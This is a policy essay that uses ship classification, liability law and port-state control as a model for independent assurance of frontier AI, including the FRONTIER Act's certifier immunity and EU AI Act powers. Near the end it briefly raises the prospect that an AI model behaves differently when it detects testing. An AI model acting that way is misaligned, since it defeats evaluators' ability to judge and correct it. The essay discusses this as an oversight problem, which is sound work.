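Whether fees are too small to cover the risk depends on the kind of claim. If NKK had lost one $5.7 million claim every year and spread the cost evenly over its 14,500 surveys, each survey would have cost about $390 more, which few shipowners would have noticed. A $1 billion claim, like Spain's, would have added about $69,000 to every survey that year. Lord Lloyd cited figures showing that ABS earned $11 million in 1990 on revenue of $122 million. ABS could have insured against ordinary cargo claims, but a billion-dollar judgment might have put it out of business.

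Some societies are now much larger. Bureau Veritas had revenue of €4.55 billion in 2016, although much of it came from other industries. *Classification Societies and Limitation of Liability*, an article in the *Tulane Law Review*, warns that claims can still vastly exceed a society's net worth or the insurance it can buy. It suggests an international convention that would define societies' duties and cap what they pay. Societies would still have to pay ordinary claims, but a very large one would not ruin them.

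The shipowner's primary duty is a weaker argument against claims by outsiders. Two parties can be at fault, and courts already hold repairers liable for damage to cargo that the shipowner also had to protect. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, adds that most owners can't afford experts as good as a society's. Even owners who can afford them need the society's approval for major repairs to keep their ships in class. The society is therefore often the party best able to prevent the loss.

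The same article argues that more defensive societies would be a good thing, because owners would have to scrap ships like the *Nicholas H* if societies refused to survey them. That seems too optimistic now that hundreds of ships sail under false flags, many with no classification society. Strict liability in one country might also push owners towards societies whose assets are elsewhere. The threat of refusal improves safety only if ports, insurers and customers turn away ships that reputable societies reject.

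The argument against limits is that they weaken the incentive to be careful and leave victims without compensation. De Bruyne thinks societies are likely to respond to liability because they are professional businesses that can weigh costs and benefits. The best evidence he cites is Zabinski and Black's finding that preventable harm to hospital patients rose in American states that capped damages for medical malpractice. Other studies have found that the threat of lawsuits has less effect on behaviour than economists expect.

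Liability probably does less to make a classification society careful than it does for a hospital, although compensation matters just as much to the victims. A hospital treats thousands of patients, so careless doctors will soon lead to claims, whereas a society may go many years without a disaster, and its managers may have moved on by the time a court decides who was to blame.

Limits on liability hurt some victims more than others. Many cargo owners have insurance, so the ruling on the *Nicholas H* mainly shifted money between insurers. Relatives of people who drowned on a ferry usually have no such protection. A rule that limits claims for cargo but allows claims for death and injury would meet most of Lord Steyn's concerns about trade.

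### The immunity in the FRONTIER Act

Section 5(q) of the FRONTIER Act protects the certifier most fully when the harm is greatest. The U.S. House text would make a licensed certifier (IVO) immune, under federal and state law, from all claims for losses that result when a catastrophic risk from a model it assessed occurs. The IVO would need a licence only at the time of the assessment, so it would stay immune for past work even if the government later revoked the licence.

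The one exception would be a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. A victim whose house burned down could not sue the IVO under the exception, however badly it had behaved. An injured victim would have to overcome several obstacles:

- The victim must prove both the misconduct and its role in the injury by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases.
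- An IVO that followed its legal duties and the government's rules and recommendations can't, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct.
- The victim can't demand the IVO's documents until the IVO has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case, and the court has ruled on any such request.

The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. That law defines it as acting intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. The law states that this is harder to prove than recklessness. It also set up a fund for people seriously injured by the products, whereas section 5 of the FRONTIER Act has no fund for victims of AI.

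Suppose an IVO's tester finds that a safeguard against biological misuse fails a third of the time. The developer wants the report by Friday, so the IVO doesn't repeat the test and approves the model anyway. Someone then uses the model to make a pathogen that kills 60 people. Their families would have to show that the IVO intended to achieve a wrongful purpose, and rushing to please a client probably wouldn't be enough. They would also have to make a plausible case before they could see the tester's notes.

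If the pathogen had killed 40 people and injured nobody else, the immunity would probably not apply, because the toll would be below the bill's threshold of 50 for a catastrophic risk. The families could then sue for ordinary negligence if state law recognised a duty of care. The IVO could therefore owe damages for the smaller disaster but not the larger one.

The immunity is one-sided in another way. It would not cover a developer's lost sales if an IVO wrongly called a model unsafe and delayed its release, because those losses would not result from a catastrophe. The developer could probably still sue unless its contract with the IVO ruled that out. An IVO that was unsure about a model would therefore face more legal risk from rejecting it than from approving it.

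| Shield at sea | What can get past it | How section 5(q) compares |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Claims by outsiders who never agreed to them | Blocks outsiders' claims over a catastrophe as well as the client's |
| No duty of care | Possibly claims for injury or recklessness, depending on the court | Blocks negligence and recklessness claims before any court considers the facts |
| Immunity for flag-state work | Claims about class in France, and most claims in the EU if the society used no public powers | Protects all of an IVO's licensed assessments, although the developer retains it |
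| Pollution conventions | Claims for intentional or reckless damage | Allows fewer exceptions, and requires no insured party to pay regardless of fault |

RINA would probably have escaped liability for the *Erika* under a rule like section 5(q), because the French court found it reckless but did not find that it had wanted a wrongful result. Spain's claim against ABS, which also rested on recklessness, would have failed at the start.

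Section 5(q) doesn't protect everyone. Victims could still sue the developer under ordinary law, and a very large developer may be able to pay large damages. The section doesn't mention the bill's compliance auditors. It is also unclear whether the immunity covers a specialist laboratory working as an IVO's subcontractor, because the bill gives subcontractors all the IVO's duties but grants immunity only to "an IVO". A small laboratory might therefore refuse the work or demand that the IVO cover any claims.

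The best argument for immunity is that IVOs might not exist without it. A nonprofit the size of METR could not survive a $1 billion judgment, so its directors might not apply for a licence. Like the owner of the *Sundancer*, the developer also controls the product and can ignore the certifier's advice.

These reasons support a limit on liability but not near-total immunity. Congress could cap the damages an IVO owes for negligence, as EU states may do for classification societies, and leave damages for recklessness uncapped. It could also make the IVO prove that it was careful, as De Bruyne suggests for societies. That would suit AI because the IVO would hold most of the evidence about what it had tested.

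### Can loss of a licence replace damages?

An IVO that approved unsafe models could lose its licence under the bill. For a small specialist, that threat might deter as strongly as unlimited damages. Suppose an IVO's whole business is worth $500 million, and another round of tests, costing $2 million, would reduce the chance of a $20 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The table shows what the tests are worth to each party.

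| Who stands to lose | Most it can lose | Value of the reduced risk |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $20 billion | $20 million |
| IVO that would lose its licence | $500 million | $500,000 |
| IVO with unlimited liability and no insurance | $500 million | $500,000 |
| Insurer that covers the IVO for $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 million |

The tests are worth doing, but the IVO would lose money on them under either rule, because it can't lose more than it owns. Unlimited liability would add little unless the law also required insurance. An insurer with $5 billion at stake would have good reason to insist on the tests or to reduce the premium by enough to pay for them.

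The calculation assumes that the government would always revoke the licence after a catastrophe, but officials might hesitate, especially if they had approved the methods that failed. Victims can sue without an official's permission, and a lawsuit can reveal documents that neither the IVO nor the government wants to publish. One advantage of revocation over damages is that the government can act before anyone is hurt.

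The threat of losing its licence is a useful deterrent for an IVO, but it can't fully replace damages, because revocation doesn't compensate victims. Section 5 sets fines for developers but none for IVOs, even if an IVO knowingly misrepresents its findings. The staff of an IVO that had lost its licence might also start a new IVO, unless the Under Secretary's rules prevented it.

### Insurance in place of a paid referee

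AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) proposes mandatory liability insurance instead of independent verification organizations (IVOs) that developers choose and pay. An insurer would assess a developer's risks and, if it underestimated them, would pay for the error from its own capital. The underwriters who founded Lloyd's Register wanted ships graded accurately because they, too, stood to lose their own money if they underestimated a risk.

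A developer could still shop around for a lenient insurer. But an insurer that attracted dangerous clients with low premiums would have to pay when something went wrong, whereas a lenient IVO would be immune. The insurer could also hire an outside assurer, who would then have reason to please the insurer rather than the developer.

The main objection is that insurers may be unable or unwilling to cover a catastrophe. They usually set premiums from records of past losses, but AI has not caused any disasters of the kind the bill describes, so they have no such records for estimating the odds. If an insurer provided $10 billion of cover and put the annual risk at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be $10 million a year. If the risk were really 1 in 100, it would be $100 million.

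The insurer would also need access to enough money to pay the claim. If it had to set aside the full $10 billion, and its investors wanted an extra 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the extra return alone would cost $500 million a year. Insurers normally reduce such costs by covering many unrelated risks, so that one year's premiums from thousands of ships pay for the few that sink. But frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and the same weakness might affect several of their models at once.

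This objection is strongest against a requirement to insure the whole loss. Congress could require a smaller amount of insurance and have developers share losses above it. The United States does this for nuclear power under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute up to a limit. The law caps their total liability, so a scheme like this still leaves others to bear losses above the cap. An insurer also has no more financial reason than an immune IVO to prevent losses beyond the amount it covers.

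Insurance also depends on the developer being liable. AI Frontiers describes a version of California's SB 813 that would have let developers earn protection from tort claims by meeting a private organisation's standards. Connecticut has created a pilot programme in which certification by an approved IVO would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. If such a rule applied alongside section 5(q), a careless certificate could make it harder for victims to recover from the developer, while the IVO that issued it paid nothing. It would also reduce the claims an insurer expected to pay, giving the insurer less reason to check whether the certificate was right.

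## Port-state control as a check on flags and certifiers

A port state is the country whose harbour a ship enters. Its inspectors don't work for the shipowner, and the shipowner can't replace them. The country has a strong reason to want sound ships, because a tanker that breaks up nearby pollutes its beaches and fishing grounds, and its taxpayers may have to pay for whatever the insurance doesn't cover. The port state can also hold a ship in harbour until the owner repairs it.

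Few parties other than port states have both the motive and the power to act against substandard ships. Flag states and classification societies can refuse a substandard ship, but both risk losing the owner's fees if they do. A coastal state that a tanker passes without stopping has the motive but little legal power to inspect it.

### From The Hague to Paris

Governments have had some power to check foreign ships since the SOLAS convention of 1929. *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017) explains that these checks became regular only when neighbouring countries agreed to coordinate them. Eight northern European states made the first such agreement at The Hague on 2 March 1978. It dealt mainly with living and working conditions on board.

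Later that month the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany after its steering gear failed. It broke into three parts and spilled more than 220,000 tons of crude oil. Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission*, an account from the German shipping authorities, also blames poor monitoring of the ship's condition, inadequate crew training and weak safety management. France suffered the damage, although Liberia had been responsible for the ship.

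The spill caused such an outcry that governments drew up a broader agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), according to the MoU's own history. Fourteen European countries signed it in January 1982, and it took effect on 1 July. It covered safety at sea and pollution as well as conditions on board. It is an administrative agreement, not a treaty, so it doesn't legally bind its members, but the EU has since made the memorandum's rules binding on EU countries. The Paris MoU now has 27 members, including Russia, which the others suspended in May 2022.

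Shipowners, classification societies and international organisations were sceptical of port-state control at first. Richard Schiferli, who ran the Paris MoU's secretariat for 21 years, recalled in SWZ Maritime in 2019 that people suspected European governments of protecting their own economic interests. The suspicion was reasonable, because a country that detains foreign ships can help its own shipowners. The memorandum reduces this danger by requiring inspectors to apply international conventions to ships of every flag. A ship also gains nothing by flying the flag of a country that has not joined a convention, because inspectors hold it to a comparable standard. According to Schiferli, most of the industry now supports port inspections, mainly because they stop owners of bad ships from undercutting everyone else.

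### From risk score to detention

The memorandum's members have amended it many times. The later text in the Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (1982) bars port officers from working for a classification society or having a commercial interest in the ships they inspect. It also has them choose ships using a shared database that gives every ship points for features that suggest danger.

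| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Oil, gas or chemical tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 |
| Flag on the black list | 1 or 2 |
| Classification society with a low or very low grade | 1 |
| Operating company with a low or very low grade | 2 |
| At least two detentions in the past 36 months | 1 |

A ship with five or more points is high-risk. A low-risk ship must meet a separate set of conditions, including a flag on the white list, a society and an operating company with the top grade, and no detentions in the past three years. All other ships are standard-risk.

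Suppose a 16-year-old bulk carrier flies the flag of Tanzania, which is near the bottom of the black list. It gets two points for its type, one for its age and two for its flag, and the total of five makes it high-risk. Officers may inspect it five months after its last inspection in the region and must do so after six months. If the owner moved it to Panama's flag, its score would fall to three and the inspection window would become 10 to 12 months. The window for a low-risk ship is 24 to 36 months.

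Some events require an earlier inspection, such as a collision on the way to port or the loss or suspension of class for safety reasons. A society's decision to withdraw or suspend a ship's class can therefore lead to an inspection by port officers.

On a routine visit to a standard-risk ship, an officer checks the certificates and looks at the bridge, living quarters, decks, cargo spaces and engine room. The officer examines the ship in more detail only if there are clear grounds, such as an invalid certificate or signs of serious corrosion. Every high-risk ship gets an expanded inspection covering 14 areas, including structure and fire safety. Older tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships get one too, even if they are not high-risk. A ship due for an expanded inspection must give 72 hours' notice of its arrival.

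Inspectors call each failure to meet a convention a deficiency. The owner may be able to correct a minor one at a later port. If a deficiency is clearly hazardous, the port state must ensure that the owner removes the hazard before the ship sails, and may detain the ship to do so. It can let the ship go to a repair yard elsewhere if the port has no suitable one. The owner can appeal, but the ship stays detained in the meantime.

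The owner pays for the inspection only if it reveals grounds for detention. This reverses the usual worry about industry-paid inspection, because an authority short of money might be too ready to detain ships. The right of appeal and the ban on commercial interests limit that temptation.

Repeated detentions can lead to a ban from every port in the region. A ship under a black-listed flag faces a ban after three detentions in 36 months, and one under a grey-listed flag after three in 24 months. The first ban lasts at least three months and the second at least 12. A third lasts at least 24 months and can become permanent. A ship under a white-listed flag faces no ban for repeated detentions, but any ship can be banned for sailing despite a detention or failing to go to the agreed repair yard.

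### How inspections become grades

The Paris MoU publishes the name of each detained ship, the reasons for the detention and the classification society that certified it. Once a year it grades flags and societies on their ships' record over the previous three years.

A flag's place on the white, grey or black list depends on a statistical test. The Paris MoU treats a detention rate of 7 percent as the benchmark and allows for chance. If officers inspected a flag's ships *N* times, and *p* is 7 percent, the limits are

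*Np* ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(*Np*(1 − *p*))).

A flag with fewer detentions than the lower limit goes on the white list, and one with more than the upper limit goes on the black list. The lower limit is 7 percent of the flag's inspections minus an allowance for chance. For Panama, which had 5,731 inspections, that is 401 minus about 32, or 369. Panama had 338 detentions, so it qualified for the white list.

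The test can rank a flag above another with a lower detention rate. Panama is on the white list with a rate of 5.9 percent, while India is on the grey list with 2.2 percent. Officers inspected Indian ships only 45 times, so a single detention was enough to keep India off the white list. Schiferli acknowledged in 2019 that some large registries stayed on the white list despite relatively high detention rates, and said the method would change. The Paris MoU now plans to introduce new methods in July 2027.

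Panama's grade also determines whether its ships can be banned for repeated detentions. They received six of the region's 33 such bans between 2023 and 2025. Panama returned to the white list in July 2026, so under the rules above its ships no longer face them.

Grading a classification society is harder, because a ship's deficiency may not be the society's fault. The crew may have broken a fire door after the last survey, for example. Deutsche Flagge's *Ranking* explains that a serious deficiency counts against the society if it had inspected the ship shortly before, or if the problem was obviously already there at its last inspection. Officers attributed only about 100 of the 688 detentions in 2025 to a society on this basis.

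The test for societies uses a benchmark of 2 percent. The table shows some results for 2023 to 2025, from the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026).

| Society | Inspections | Detentions that count against it | Rate | Limit for the top grade | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Bureau of Shipping | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% | 107 | High |
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% | 335 | High |
| Lloyd's Register | 11,729 | 25 | 0.21% | 209 | High |
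| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% | 118 | High |
| ClassNK | 8,908 | 42 | 0.47% | 156 | High |
| Polish Register of Shipping | 559 | 3 | 0.54% | 5 | High |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% | 1 | Low |

Lloyd's Register could have had eight times as many of these detentions and kept its top grade. The grade therefore gives a large society little reason to become stricter, though the published numbers might give it one. A smaller society can lose the grade more easily. The Polish Register of Shipping was only a few detentions away from losing its top grade, which it advertises on its website in *PRS once again among the highest-ranked recognized organizations in the Paris MoU*.

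Owners also have a reason to care about the grade. A ship can't be low-risk unless its society has the top grade, so the owner of an otherwise excellent ship can more than double the time between inspections by switching to one with that grade. This discourages class-hopping, but it has little effect on the owner of a bad ship, which couldn't qualify as low-risk anyway.

The Paris MoU has also published a list of poorly performing combinations of flag and society. Laursen (2012) reports in *Flag and Class* that Schiferli saw a clear relationship between black-listed flags and the organisations that inspected for them. If a registry is too weak to supervise its societies, port authorities that grade both can at least show other governments and insurers which flags and societies perform poorly.

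### The latest figures

Officers in the Paris MoU region carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found deficiencies in 60 percent of them. They detained ships 688 times, or in 4.18 percent of inspections, and banned 19 ships. The detention rate has risen for two years and is well above the 2019 rate of 2.99 percent. The Paris MoU found no single type of deficiency that explains the increase, and fears that standards may be declining.

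The lists changed little, with 40 flags now on the white list, 19 on the grey list and ten on the black list. Over three years, officers detained ships in 32 percent of inspections of Cameroon-flagged vessels, compared with 4.4 percent for Liberia and 3.2 percent for the Marshall Islands. A society needs at least 60 inspections in three years to receive its own grade, and 31 societies qualified (Paris MoU, 2026). Smaller societies share a single entry, which has by far the worst record. About 10 percent of inspections of the ships they certified led to a detention that counted against the certifier.

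### Do port inspections make ships safer?

The most direct evidence comes from ships inspected more than once. In *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) used 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. In 874 repeat inspections, they found 63 percent fewer reported deficiencies than at the previous inspection.

Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway. Officers record an unusually long list of deficiencies partly because a ship is in bad condition and partly because they inspected it on a bad day, so the second inspection is likely to find fewer. Owners may also repair the items on the list without improving how they maintain the ship. The Swedish fall of 63 percent is still large enough to be good evidence that owners correct what officers write down, but it is weaker evidence that fewer ships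 sink.

In *The Econometrics of Maritime Safety*, Knapp (2007) combined 183,000 port inspections with records of 11,000 accidents. Inspections had a measurable effect on the chance of a "very serious casualty", the shipping term for an accident involving the loss of a ship, deaths or severe pollution, but no measurable effect on less serious accidents. This may be because inspections mostly catch the gravest defects, or because owners report minor accidents less reliably, which would make an effect harder to find.

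Knapp also thought port states could better choose which ships to inspect. The flag is only one of many useful warning signs, and Knapp recommended adding others, including changes of owner and of classification society. The Paris risk score includes neither, so a ship gets no extra risk points when its owner has just moved it out of a strict society.

The Paris MoU introduced the risk score in 2011, when it stopped trying to inspect ships at similar intervals. Between 2008 and 2017, annual inspections in the region fell from about 24,000 to 18,000 and detentions from about 1,200 to 700. The detention rate fell from 5 to 4 percent, even though officers were concentrating on riskier ships, which should have raised it. Ships may therefore have improved, but owners could also have scrapped old ships for commercial reasons or sent them elsewhere.

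A similar agreement in the Asia-Pacific region, the Tokyo MoU, covered 35,546 inspections in 2025. According to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, officials point to a falling casualty rate that correlates strongly with the detention rate. But better ships would lower both rates whether or not inspections had caused the improvement.

### The same ship in two ports

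Ships face very different inspections in different countries, even under the same rules. Graziano and colleagues studied 32,206 inspections by 25 European countries in 2014 and 2015, all under the same EU directive. Officers in one country found at least one deficiency in 69 percent of inspections, while those in another found one in 20 percent. Detention rates ranged from zero to 11.8 percent.

Some countries receive worse ships, so Graziano and colleagues adjusted for each ship's type, age and flag and for the kind of inspection. After the adjustment, inspectors in five countries were still more than 40 percentage points less likely to find a deficiency than inspectors in the country most likely to find one. The study kept the countries anonymous, so outsiders can't use it to tell which countries' clean reports to discount.

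Graziano and colleagues also asked whether differences between inspectors explained the results. They had data on the training of 845 inspectors, including former deck officers, ship's engineers and naval architects. An inspector's background changed the chance of detention by at most 1 percentage point. Team size had a much larger effect. Two inspectors were 3.8 percentage points more likely than one to detain a similar ship, and three or more were 14 points more likely than one.

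Part of this effect may arise because authorities send more inspectors to ships they already suspect. But extra inspectors can also look at more of a ship in the same time. More than half of the inspections used only one inspector, so some countries could probably find more defects by sending a second.

### What port inspections miss

Owners can choose ports with weaker inspections, a practice called port-shopping. Schiferli recalls that when Europe was the only region with serious inspections, owners moved bad ships to the Mediterranean, the Black Sea, the Indian Ocean, West Africa and Latin America. Those regions set up their own inspection agreements from 1992 onwards. There are now nine regional agreements, and the United States runs a separate system. Schiferli wrote in 2019 that some of the agreements had hardly developed since they were set up.

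The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships also pass through its members' coastal waters without entering a port, which puts them outside its inspection system. A spill from one of these ships would do as much damage as a spill from one that had called at a port.

Such ships can also distort the grades. The Russian Maritime Register of Shipping, which IACS excluded in 2022, still has the top grade, with no detentions against it in 146 inspections over three years. But it had fewer than ten inspections in 2025, and many of the tankers that matter most to its record now stay away from European ports.

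Port officers also miss some of the same defects as the classification society. They start from certificates that the society issued, and a routine visit doesn't include the ballast tanks, where corrosion led to the sinking of the *Erika*. If two inspectors each catch 80 percent of dangerous defects and their misses are independent, only 4 percent of defects escape both. If they miss the same defects, the second inspection adds nothing and 20 percent still go undetected.

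Owners and registries can also prepare for an inspection. The Marshall Islands registry warns owners about common deficiencies when their ships approach strict ports, and Panama now inspects higher-risk ships before they reach the Paris region, according to MarineLink's *Panama Reinstated on Paris MoU White List* (2026). Schiferli welcomed such warnings in 2012 because they lead to repairs. The warnings also mean a ship may be in better condition on its way to Rotterdam than elsewhere.

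A port state can also abuse its power, as shipowners feared in 1982. In spring 2026, China sharply increased its detentions of Panama-flagged ships after Panama's supreme court cancelled a Hong Kong company's concession to run two ports at the Panama Canal. The Maritime Executive's *FMC Chair Concerned China is Weaponizing Inspections of Panama-Flag Ships* reports that Laura DiBella, who chairs the U.S. Federal Maritime Commission, accused China of retaliation. China denied targeting the flag and said the ships had been involved in incidents with fishing vessels. Detentions have since dropped, but many owners have left Panama's registry. Detentions can thus make owners leave a flag that nobody has shown to be unsafe.

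### Who could be the port for AI?

The AI equivalent of a port state would need the same motive and power. It would have to bear some of the harm from an unsafe model and be able to withhold something the developer wants. The developer should not be able to choose or dismiss it. There are at least four candidates.

| Possible port | What it could withhold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government that controls a large market | Permission to sell there | May favour its own companies or use its power for other ends |
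| Public testing institute | A favourable finding | Can't stop a release unless the law lets it |
| Large customer | Its business | Cares more about its own losses than the public's |
| Cloud provider | Computing capacity | May invest in the developer, compete with it or need its fees |

Large customers can do something similar. Oil companies already vet the tankers they hire, and a bank that buys an AI system could refuse any model whose assurer had a poor record. But the bank would mainly care whether the system protected its customers' data and gave correct answers. It would have much less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen.

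A cloud provider has more direct power, because it could refuse to run a model without a credible certificate. This could include models that a developer uses only internally, if the developer rents the computers. But the largest AI developers are among a cloud provider's best customers, so it would have a similar reason to be lenient as an assurer they paid. Some developers also build their own data centres, and a cloud provider could not refuse to run the models there.

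A public testing institute such as Britain's AI Security Institute has experts and doesn't depend on developers' fees. Without legal powers, though, it can test a model only if the developer agrees, and it can't block the model's release. A port officer, by contrast, can board a ship without the captain's consent and stop it from leaving. The strongest arrangement would probably combine an institute's expertise with a government's control over access to its market.

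Losing a market would hurt a developer more than most fines would. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine for obstructing an independent verification organization (IVO) has the same maximum for every developer, whereas the cost of a sales ban would rise roughly in proportion to the developer's size.

### American powers over a finished model

The FRONTIER Act would give the government two powers similar to a port state's. It could order an extra assessment at any time, and it could suspend or restrict a model after an IVO reported an imminent catastrophic risk.

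Both powers might depend too much on the IVO. If the developer's own IVO did the extra assessment, that would be like asking a classification society to check its own survey. An IVO that had missed a danger, or kept quiet about it, would also be unlikely to report it to the Secretary. A port officer, by contrast, can board a ship without the society's permission. The government could get closer to that independence by giving extra assessments to a different IVO or to its own testers, and by choosing some models at random. This would resemble the backchecks in Gujarat.

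IVOs would be harder to grade than classification societies. An IVO with two clients would write about four regular reports a year. Even if the government checked every one, it would take 15 years to reach the 60 inspections that the Paris MoU requires before it grades a society. Officials would do better to publish each serious disagreement between an IVO and the second tester, with an explanation of what the IVO had missed. These explanations would also help other IVOs avoid the same mistakes.

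The U.S. government has already held up models without the FRONTIER Act. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model at the government's request.

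These events show that a government can stop a model quickly, but they are much weaker evidence that it stops the right ones. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose details of the framework. The Paris MoU, by contrast, publishes its criteria and the reasons for each detention, and owners can appeal. Without published criteria and reasons, outsiders can't distinguish a safety decision from a political one, a problem that also arises with China's detentions of Panamanian ships. They also can't learn whether the government disagreed with an outside assurer, so the assurer's mistakes don't hurt its reputation.

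### The European Union as a port

The EU's AI Act comes closer to port-state control, since it covers general-purpose models offered in Europe wherever the developer is based. Under article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code. Under article 93, it can ask the developer to comply with the act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

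The Commission can therefore disagree with a developer's chosen assurer and act on the disagreement. An assurer that expected the Commission to test the same AI model would have more reason to be careful. In the simple model of an assurer with five large clients, honesty paid only if the chance of exposure was above 16 percent. If the Commission re-examined one in four approved AI models and always detected a false approval, it would raise that chance to at least 25 percent.

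Port officers must inspect a high-risk ship every six months, whether or not anyone has complained. The EU AI Act sets no such schedule for the European Commission, which may evaluate a model if the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate Europe-wide risks, particularly after a warning from the act's scientific panel. The Commission could adopt a similar schedule for the most capable models only if the law allowed it to inspect without a specific reason.

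The Commission would also need enough testers. Graziano and colleagues found that bigger inspection teams detained more ships, and AI evaluators are scarcer than ship inspectors. If the Commission hired the same few experts as the developers' assurers, it might repeat the assurers' mistakes. Its testers would add most by checking what the assurers had not, such as how a model behaves when it has no sign that anyone is testing it.

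A developer could respond by not releasing a model in Europe, as owners of bad ships once avoided European ports. It would lose European customers, and the loss would grow if other large markets adopted similar checks. Withholding the model wouldn't fully protect Europeans, because someone could use it elsewhere to make a pathogen that spread to Europe.

### Models that never enter a port

The most serious objection is that a developer can use a model internally without selling it, and Apollo Research sees some of the worst risks in internal use. Such a model is like a tanker that sails past the coast without calling at a port, where it could be inspected. The AI Act is tied to the European market and largely exempts research and development done before a model reaches that market, so a model kept for a developer's own research could escape inspection in the EU.

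Governments could extend their reach by judging the developer as well as the product. The Paris risk score for ships already includes a grade for the operating company, based on all the company's ships that officers have inspected in the region, and a ban on one ship counts against the others. A government could similarly refuse to admit a developer's public model until inspectors had examined how the company controlled its internal ones. It would first have to require developers to disclose their internal models, because it might not otherwise know they existed.

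This would work only while the developer wanted to sell in that market. A developer that expected its internal models to be worth more than its sales could leave the market and keep developing them. Inspection would then depend on the country that hosts its computers and staff. That country may gain the most from the developer's success, so it may have less reason to be strict than a port state, which bears the damage from a ship and earns nothing from it.

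## Where the comparison between ships and AI systems holds and fails

Supporters of industry-paid AI assurance could appeal to the record of ship classification as follows:

1. Classification has been useful even though shipowners pay for it.
2. It has been useful because certain conditions held.
3. Frontier AI meets those conditions, or could meet them.
4. Assurance that AI developers pay for could therefore be useful too.

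The first premise is reasonable. Insurers and charterers still rely on class, and port officers rarely blame a detained ship's defects on one of the large societies. The second is less certain, because nobody can rerun the history of shipping without one of the conditions to see what happens. Six of them seem to matter most:

- some parties lose money if the certificate is wrong;
- failures are frequent and visible enough to correct the rules;
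- the certifier has many clients and can afford to lose any one of them;
- technical standards are settled;
- the object changes slowly between surveys;
- the object behaves the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it.

If frontier AI doesn't meet one of these conditions, developer-paid assurance might still work, because another arrangement could make up for the missing condition. But the shipping record would be weaker evidence that developer-paid assurance will work.

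### Who loses money if the certificate is wrong

When a classed ship sinks, its insurers pay, so they have a reason to notice which societies' certificates they can trust. Few insurers have to pay when a frontier AI system causes harm, so few have the same reason to judge its certifiers.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Munich Re has insured companies against deteriorating model performance since 2018, and newer policies cover false statements by AI systems or the cost of responding to deepfakes. Other insurers are excluding AI from ordinary liability policies. The study relied on public materials, so it shows what insurers advertise rather than what they would pay.

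AI developers have had trouble buying enough insurance. According to EconoFact, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI could not get as much cover as it might need for the lawsuits it could face. Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus, filed in October 2026, that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers' *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). The settlement was only 1.5 times the $1 billion of damage that counts as catastrophic under the FRONTIER Act.

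Leung and colleagues think the most novel difficulty is that many businesses depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $10 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, costing $100 million, and will face more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. If all the businesses use the same model and their claims all come at once, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. An insurer that excludes AI from its policies to avoid that loss also loses its reason to care whether the model's certificate is right.

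Cyber insurance had similar problems and overcame some of them. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, insurers realised that policies written without cyberattacks in mind might cover them, and by 2020 the Lloyd's market required clearer wording in property contracts. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, on the OECD's AI site, argues that AI insurance could mature in the same way if insurers demanded good risk management from their customers. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to help such a market develop.

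Parties other than insurers also have money at stake. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, expects investors and large corporate customers to demand audits too (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). These parties would lose money if a model failed its users, but much less if it harmed strangers, so this condition could hold for ordinary failures but mostly not for catastrophes.

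### Learning from failures

Classification societies keep large databases of the damage their surveyors find and use them to revise their rules. Most of what a society learns this way comes from damage that did not sink the ship. If surveyors find cracks in the same place on several ships of one design, the society can change its rules before any of them breaks up. A US National Academies report on the safety of offshore drilling recommends a similar database for drilling equipment.

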